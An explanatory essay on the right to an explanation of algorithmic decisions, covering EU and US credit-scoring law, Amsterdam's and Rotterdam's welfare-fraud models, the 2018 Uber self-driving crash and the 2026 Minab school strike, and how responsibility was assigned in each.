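The judgment emphasizes CK's ability to understand the explanation more than her ability to check it. Anyone with the expert's formula and a calculator could recompute her score, but the formula might mean little to her. She would understand a plain sentence about her address much more easily, though she couldn't tell whether it was true. The word "actually" in the judgment makes an invented explanation unlawful, but proving that it was invented would still require access to the system.

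The CJEU's approach to trade secrets offers a way to get that access. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court has to do this case by case, so the CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret.

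This procedure protects the customer only if the official who receives the material can understand it, and a company may be able to avoid the procedure altogether. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, advises companies to have a simple explanation ready so that they don't need to disclose technical details. The advice is sensible and may well get customers clearer answers, but nobody outside the company may ever compare the simple explanation with the calculation.

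### When one company scores and another decides

In 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The bureau can therefore owe an explanation to the person it scored, even though she has no contract with it. Otherwise, a scoring company could easily avoid the GDPR's ban on purely automated decisions, and the duty to explain their logic, by arguing that it only supplies a number and its clients make the decisions.

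The explanation is still split between the two companies. Suppose the phone company in the invented example accepts anyone who scores 2.5 or lower. The scoring company can explain why the customer scored 3, but it may not know the cut-off or whether the phone company considered anything else. The phone company can tell her that she scored 3 and needed 2.5 or lower, but it can explain the 3 only if the scoring company sends the reasons with the score. A buyer that wants to answer its customers' questions has to ask for those reasons in its contract with the scoring company, before anyone complains.

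Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, examined both the credit bureau and the company that used its score in a similar case. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had automatically refused a consumer's application based on a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. Neither company had told him about this, according to *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* by noyb, the campaign group that brought the complaint. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ruled that the bureau had made an unlawful automated decision and had failed to explain its logic. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority accepted the supplier's automated check as necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling the consumer too little.

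In CK's case, the CJEU only interpreted the law and left the dispute to the court in Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since the Federal Administrative Court had ruled in her favour. In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the CJEU's judgment to another person's complaint, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes. The article does not name the agency, but the agency merged with another company on the same day in 2021 as Bisnode did, so it was very probably the same firm. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that it held no specific scores for the complainant, but it emerged during the proceedings that it had sent companies a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness".

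The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but it did not identify the secrets or submit them for assessment, despite repeated requests from the court. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its logic. A company that wants to rely on trade secrecy therefore has to submit the secret for assessment.

Later Austrian rulings have made the right harder to use. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments. The credit bureau objected that it should not have to explain itself merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to a decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that a mere possibility is not enough.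 Before ordering an explanation of the logic, a court must establish that a specific decision relied heavily on the score and significantly affected the person.

The ruling follows from the wording of the GDPR, which ties the duty to an actual decision. But to get an explanation from the bureau, customers need evidence of how another company used the score, and that company may never have told them that it used one. CK at least had a refusal that mentioned her creditworthiness, while someone who finds that an online shop no longer offers payment by invoice has much less evidence.

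On the same day, the court decided that the general economic statistics a bureau feeds into a score are not personal data, even when the bureau uses them to score a particular person. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the man who brought the case had argued that the statistics were about him because the bureau chose them by his age and place of residence. The court left open whether the bureau must disclose them as part of the logic behind a score. That could matter a lot to a customer who learns that her address lowered her score and wants to know what statistics the bureau used for her neighbourhood.

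In late 2025 a German court went further in the case that led to the SCHUFA ruling. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a SCHUFA score of 85.96%. The administrative court in Wiesbaden decided that SCHUFA must explain the specific factors and weighting behind her score, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. General information about how SCHUFA calculates scores was not enough. The court ordered the regional data protection authority to make SCHUFA improve its answer, but let the authority choose how.

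### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low. It must give the reasons it relied on, such as a short credit history or too much existing debt, but it doesn't have to explain how each one lowered her score. A description of what would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggested, would tell her more. But an American applicant normally hears from the lender within 30 days and doesn't have to win a lawsuit first.

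American law also treats bought scores differently. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The lender must also tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The explanation therefore has to come from the lender, which needs a supplier that provides these factors with every score. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling lets people demand an explanation directly from the scoring company, but only if they can show that the buyer relied heavily on the score.

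Complex models make it harder to give accurate reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces these rules for many lenders, said in guidance that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau added that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible for some black-box models. The guidance only interprets the law, and the bureau can withdraw it without going through Congress. The duty would remain, because the Act and Regulation B require specific reasons and make no exception for complex models.

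### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an operator bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the operator must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

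Unlike the right CK used, this right also covers decisions made by people who relied on an AI system's output. But it applies only to AI systems, whereas the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind. A formula that somebody wrote by hand, with equal weights for every fact, might not count as AI. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would probably still govern a case like CK's.

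The Act puts the duty on the operator, even when the operator buys its scores from another company. To help operators explain decisions, the Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give them instructions for use, including, where applicable, information on how the system can help explain its output. A supplier may be able to meet this requirement with a general description that is of little use to a particular customer.

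The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. This delay would leave Article 86 with little practical effect until then, because the article depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk.

### How much of the secrecy is chosen

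Dun & Bradstreet kept its method from CK, citing trade secrecy. Nothing in the judgments suggests that the firm was unable to follow its own calculation, and the expert thought the firm could write it down as a simple formula.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this is common, and that debates about AI pay too much attention to technical opacity. Like Rudin, they argue that operators and developers could often choose a more readable model with little loss of accuracy. Even when nobody can follow a model's calculations, its developer can disclose what it was designed to achieve, what data it was trained on and how often it is wrong. They therefore don't think people should accept claims of technical opacity without question.

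They analyse secrecy as a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party relies on another that knows more and has its own interests, as when an employer can't see how hard an employee works. In their view, organisations that make important decisions about people act partly on the public's behalf, and secrecy makes it easier for them to save money or hide bias at the public's expense. Companies usually defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would let competitors copy their work or let applicants cheat.

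The argument about copying has some force, because a firm that spends years developing a scoring method may not recover its costs if a rival can read the method in a court file. But Cofone and Strandburg point out that trade secrets normally last only until a competitor works out the method from the product or invents it independently. That is very difficult with a scoring system, because its results are scattered among thousands of people who each see only their own. The scoring company may also have exclusive data that it collected cheaply through other business. It can then get long protection without making the large investment that is supposed to justify it.

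Secrecy can also prevent the market from rewarding good scoring systems. A phone company that buys scores never finds out whether the people it refused would have paid their bills, so it has difficulty judging the scores. If buyers and the public cannot tell a good system from a bad one, protecting secrecy may reward the developer of the worse one.

The fear of cheating, or *gaming*, is also sometimes justified. Tax authorities have good reason not to publish exactly what triggers an audit. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who organised online to exploit the company's software, although Uber found and closed some of the loopholes. But Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk only if four conditions hold. The system must rely on imperfect stand-ins for what the operator wants to know. People must be able to change the facts it relies on. The change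 must be worth the effort or expense. And it must improve their result without making them any more deserving of it. Someone who pays off a debt after learning that it lowered her score is therefore not gaming the system.

The facts named in CK's case mostly fail this test. She could not change her date of birth, and few people would move house to get a €10 phone contract. She might have given a relative's address, so the firm would have some reason not to publish its rating of every street, but that is a weak reason for refusing to tell her that her own address counted against her.

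Cofone and Strandburg recommend giving different information to different people, rather than having every company publish everything. The CJEU did much the same when it let a court see what a customer might not. They suggest that operators start by disclosing how often their systems make each kind of error and how the errors and decisions are distributed among social groups. These figures would not help a competitor copy the system or an applicant cheat it. If they showed a large gap between groups, the operator would have to justify itself or disclose more.

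Their argument is convincing for credit scores but less so for models like those that detect race in X-rays, where researchers could not find the cue even with full access. Knowing the training data and error rates would help a regulator judge such a model, but it would not give a patient or applicant the reason for one decision. Legal pressure seems to have made some scoring companies more open. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, lists the CJEU's case law and planned German legislation among the reasons for SCHUFA's recent transparency initiative. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper from Germany's consumer federation vzbv, says that this legislation will start to apply in November 2026 and that companies cannot make blanket claims of trade secrecy.

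The case for secrecy is weakest when a public body builds its own system, because taxpayers have already paid for the work and there is no competitor to protect it from. The case is similarly weak when a government commissions a custom system, since the price can include the cost of openness. Even so, Cofone and Strandburg note that some public bodies claim trade secrecy for software they developed themselves. New York City does not tell parents in detail how its school admissions lottery works, and officials cite both trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game it.

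## Amsterdam's open welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam was far more open about the software it built to screen welfare applications. It chose a model that people can read, described it in a public register, and gave reporters the code when they asked. The city began designing the project, called Smart Check, in 2019 and abandoned it in 2023 after a trial on real applicants.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, studied the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these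 investigations find no wrongdoing.

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess.

### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a modern version of the additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier welfare payments and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model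 flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

Anyone with the model can see what each input adds to the score. Suppose an applicant starts at zero on the log-odds scale, her earlier welfare payments add 0.3, her savings subtract 0.2 and her third address adds 0.3 (all invented figures). The total of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60, so the model flags her. Without the third address, she would score 0.52 and pass, so a caseworker can tell her that she was flagged because of it. But the model can't show whether people with three addresses make more mistakes or whether investigators checked them more closely in the past.

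That doubt applied to every input, because the model had learned from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could learn the same bias. The city also admitted that its staff had used some judgment when labeling which past cases were worth investigating.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national register of government software, describes three steps that followed a flag. One employee checked whether the case needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision, so a flag did not lead directly to a refusal. The city also trained staff not to trust the score too readily.

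### What welfare clients objected to

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and other representatives who advised it on welfare policy. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, which carries the city's own account, lists three objections:

- The model treated personal facts such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory.
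- It processed a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded to the first objection by removing age and some other inputs. In the register, it answered the second by arguing that a more accurate model would subject fewer people to needless investigations. This answer counted only the people who would be investigated, whereas the council had counted everyone whose data the model would process. It also depended on the model being more accurate than caseworkers, which the city had yet to show on live applications.

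The city did little to put the project under democratic control. It published the register entry in spring 2023, but told the elected city council about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking for its approval. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system.

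### Which errors count as unfair

The city tested the first model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

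These comparisons depend on what is counted. Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the first model, and the rest of this table can be calculated from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation, per 100 applicants | 47 | 60 |
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 40% | 33% |
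| Share of people not warranting investigation who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the fourth row, because flags against them were more often wrong, but it was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every other measure of flagging. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

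A model that met this standard perfectly would still look unfair by another. Suppose it wrongly flagged 14 in every 100 people in each group. Of the 100 non-Dutch applicants, 40 did not warrant investigation, so about one in three of those 40 would be investigated needlessly. Among the 53 Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, the figure would be about one in four. As long as the first row differs between the groups, no adjustment can make all these measures equal unless the model stops wrongly flagging people. The first row is also open to question, because it rests on officials' judgments about who deserved investigation.

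### How the city corrected the model

The city used reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. If each Western problem case counts as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, both groups have 50. The program then adjusts the cases without problems in the opposite direction, so that these also come to 50 in each group. Nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted records, so inputs that stand in for nationality improve the model's predictions less.

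The correction worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of false flags, and the city's internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that this got worse after the correction. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

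Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of this kind of problem. A model that treats migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. An auditor can always check smaller groups, but these contain fewer cases, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The pilot

The city then piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and ended that August.

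Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly increased them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The city gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its figures and code, which makes its version easier to check, but it too relied on totals the city had calculated. Neither side had an ideal comparison, because Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no results from the old method for the same months.

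Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra investigations to the model's training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many of these cases will tend to overestimate how many people should be investigated. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, and the city could have raised it.

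Nobody has explained why the bias changed. Seeing how every input affected the score did not show why the mistakes now fell on different people. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men, a 22% difference would amount to about 21 people. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the model treated both sexes alike. But if it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

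De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it. De Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

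### Rotterdam's closed model

Rotterdam had also scored welfare recipients, but its officials could answer far fewer questions about the results. The consultancy Accenture built the first version of the model, and the city took over development in 2018. The model combined many decision trees, which made it much harder to understand than Amsterdam's. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the people it scored did not know whether they were on its list of suspects, or why.

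Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, examined the model in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, found no way to trace the choices officials had made on ethical questions. Welfare recipients could not properly see what part the model played when the city called them in for a new check. The report also warned that using poor literacy as an input could bias the model's results, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The Pulitzer Center reports that Rotterdam suspended the model that year after a critical outside review.

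Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the code, the training data and the model. In earlier investigations, getting such material from governments had taken more than a year of argument. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that Rotterdam officials sent some of the key information by accident. With the working model, the reporters could score anonymised residents and invented applicants. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe this scoring as a realistic test of how the model would treat people with different characteristics.

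The reporters found that Rotterdam's model discriminated by ethnicity and gender, and against people who spoke little Dutch. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so its officials could not say whether the model was biased. They had everything they needed to find out, because they could have compared results across groups without being able to read the complex model, as researchers did with the X-ray models.

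### What openness achieved

Amsterdam, too, found Smart Check's bias by counting errors in each group rather than by reading the model. The readable model showed how an application got its score, but the city needed a trial to learn whether the scores were accurate. The city also had to choose a measure of fairness to judge whether the errors were fairly spread, and it could not make that choice by calculation.

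Testing also could not settle whether the city should score applicants at all. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use records of past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do, and asked why Amsterdam did not instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That objection would apply even if the model were perfectly accurate. IJmker thought the city's many protocols had obscured such political questions, including what kind of profiling the city considered justified.

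Even so, openness limited the harm. The city found the first model's bias before any applicant faced an investigation because of it, and found the second model's bias before putting that model into full use. Openness also let outsiders look for faults the city had missed. When reporters requested the model and its documents in 2023, the city supplied them immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote their own tests and city staff ran them on the real data, which revealed the problem with parents.

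The arrangement had weaknesses. The reporters had to trust the totals they received, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The public register entry is also partly out of date. Last changed in September 2025, it marks Smart Check as out of use but still says that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. It does not mention the pilot's results.

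The project also revealed bias in the process it was meant to replace. The city had tested its caseworkers for comparison, which few operators do before introducing a model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. In an example of the double-standard problem, the city stopped the model because it could not rule out discrimination, although its own figures suggested that its caseworkers were discriminating. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project meant returning to a biased process.

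The city still had a case for stopping, since the pilot gave little evidence that the model would do better. But stopping left the caseworkers' bias in place. In October 2023 the city's executive had told its auditors in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by mid-2025 the city had postponed it several times.

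## A fatal driverless-car crash and an air strike: who answered for them

Amsterdam could end its trial before the model did much damage. When a system has already contributed to a death, someone has to say who was at fault. In February 2018 The Economist imagined a driverless taxi that kills a person. If nobody could find out why the taxi's vision system made the choices it did, it might be hard to tell whether the manufacturer or the maintenance firm was to blame. The magazine thought such a court case was still a few years away.

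On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had developed the driving software and also operated the car. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recordings and used them in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) to reconstruct what the software did.

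The car, a modified Volvo, detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from what objects of that type usually do and where this one had been. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was.

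The table shows how the software classified Herzberg. The last column, calculated from the recorded speeds, gives the steady deceleration, in metres per second squared, needed to stop the car just short of her, assuming the brakes responded at once.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | 2.0 |
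| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Standing still or along the next lane | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late |

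Uber let the software brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and police tests showed the car could brake at about 9 on that road. For the first three seconds after detecting Herzberg, the software could therefore have stopped the car with moderate braking. It didn't brake for her because it never predicted she would walk into the car's lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency, so that the software could check whether the danger was real or the safety driver could take over, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software gave Vasquez no warning when this second began. When it ended, braking within Uber's limit could not prevent the crash, and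 Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The one-second delay in braking may have reduced Herzberg's chance of surviving, but removing it would not have prevented the crash. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching maximum braking from none took 1.4 seconds. Even if the software had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would probably still have hit her at 30 miles per hour or more. To avoid her, the software needed to predict her path correctly a second or two earlier.

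### What the records explained

The records show that several design choices contributed to the crash. Each time the software gave Herzberg a new label, it discarded her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for them. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

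Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could run together.

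This left Vasquez as the main protection against a collision. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and took the second person out of the car, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Uber's test division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

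Video from that night shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as the failures become rarer.

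Investigators found no relevant mechanical defect, and the driving system reported no sensor faults during the trip, so The Economist's dilemma between manufacturer and maintenance firm did not arise.

### Why the labels kept changing

The records do not show why the software labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and never a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that did not allow for jaywalkers. That better explains why the software predicted her path wrongly than why it mislabelled her. According to the final report, the software could recognise pedestrians and, if it kept that label on someone long enough, could predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk. The final report also says that identifying objects is challenging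 for any automated driving system, which is true but doesn't explain this failure.

The bicycle is an obvious possible cause, since a person walking beside one has an unusual outline. The technical report doesn't describe a test of this, but an engineer could run one by removing the bicycle from the recorded sensor data and rerunning the software, much as researchers edited X-rays to find out what COVID-19 models relied on.

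Uber reduced the danger without explaining why the software had chosen those labels. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes, so a wrong label does less damage. It then ran the crash data through a September 2018 version, which it said recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was the company's own simulation of a crash it already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other unusual pedestrians.

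The NTSB found causes even without that explanation. Everyone involved knew that a test system would sometimes misidentify things, so the NTSB could ask whether Uber had prepared adequately for such mistakes. It concluded that Uber had not.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its safety drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross there (possibly while impaired by drugs), and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings have no direct legal force. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

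Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. The company faced no criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She returned the case to the local office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

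Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to react instantly in such a situation. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

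What Vasquez was looking at remains disputed. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. She pleaded guilty, so there was no trial to test these accounts or the argument about Uber's share of the blame.

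The Economist was therefore too pessimistic about finding the causes. But the employee who was criminally convicted had no say in the braking rules, the disabling of the Volvo system or the decision to have one person in the car.

### What is known about the strike on Minab

The second case involves many more deaths and much less public evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Air Force Times reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials.

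The country responsible is fairly clear, though the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, US officials confirmed to reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Israel denied any role, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* describes how President Trump first blamed Iran, then expressed uncertainty, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings.

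Outdated data is the best-supported cause of the strike. WRTV reports that US Central Command used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Reuters (2026) reported in March that it was unclear how the old data had come to be used.

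The US military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a single program in which staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes instead of hours or days. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. The public record does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it, or only displayed a target that people had already chosen. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon this question on 12 March.

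Reports also differ about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was reportedly running inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could describe the same process if people reviewed the points Claude identified and turned some into targets. Neither account shows that Claude had anything to do with the school.

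### Why nobody caught the mistake

Unnamed officials have given reporters several explanations of why no one noticed the data was old. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Satellite photos showed the new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to compare old photos with new ones.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a different account from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's own targeting platform contained alerts for staff to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder relays a third account, from the Los Angeles Times, in which an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed the note, and the military's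 computer systems did not share information with each other.

In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the review named four factors: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline overstates the summary by mentioning only AI.

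Some of this disagreement is only about words, because relying too heavily on software is also a human failing. But the disagreement over the warnings is about facts. If Semafor's sources are right, the reviewers did roughly what they could with bad information, whereas if CNN's are right, someone with authority chose to skip a check that might have saved the children.

All of these accounts could be true even if the software were fully transparent. If a database lists a school as part of a naval base, even a program whose every step is readable will pass on the wrong coordinates. The software may have contributed by speeding up the work. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that people now have very little time to check that a target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that such deaths often came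 from unchecked assumptions even before AI, and that AI that copies existing tasks can make the same errors faster. How far this applies to Minab depends on how long people spent reviewing the school, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

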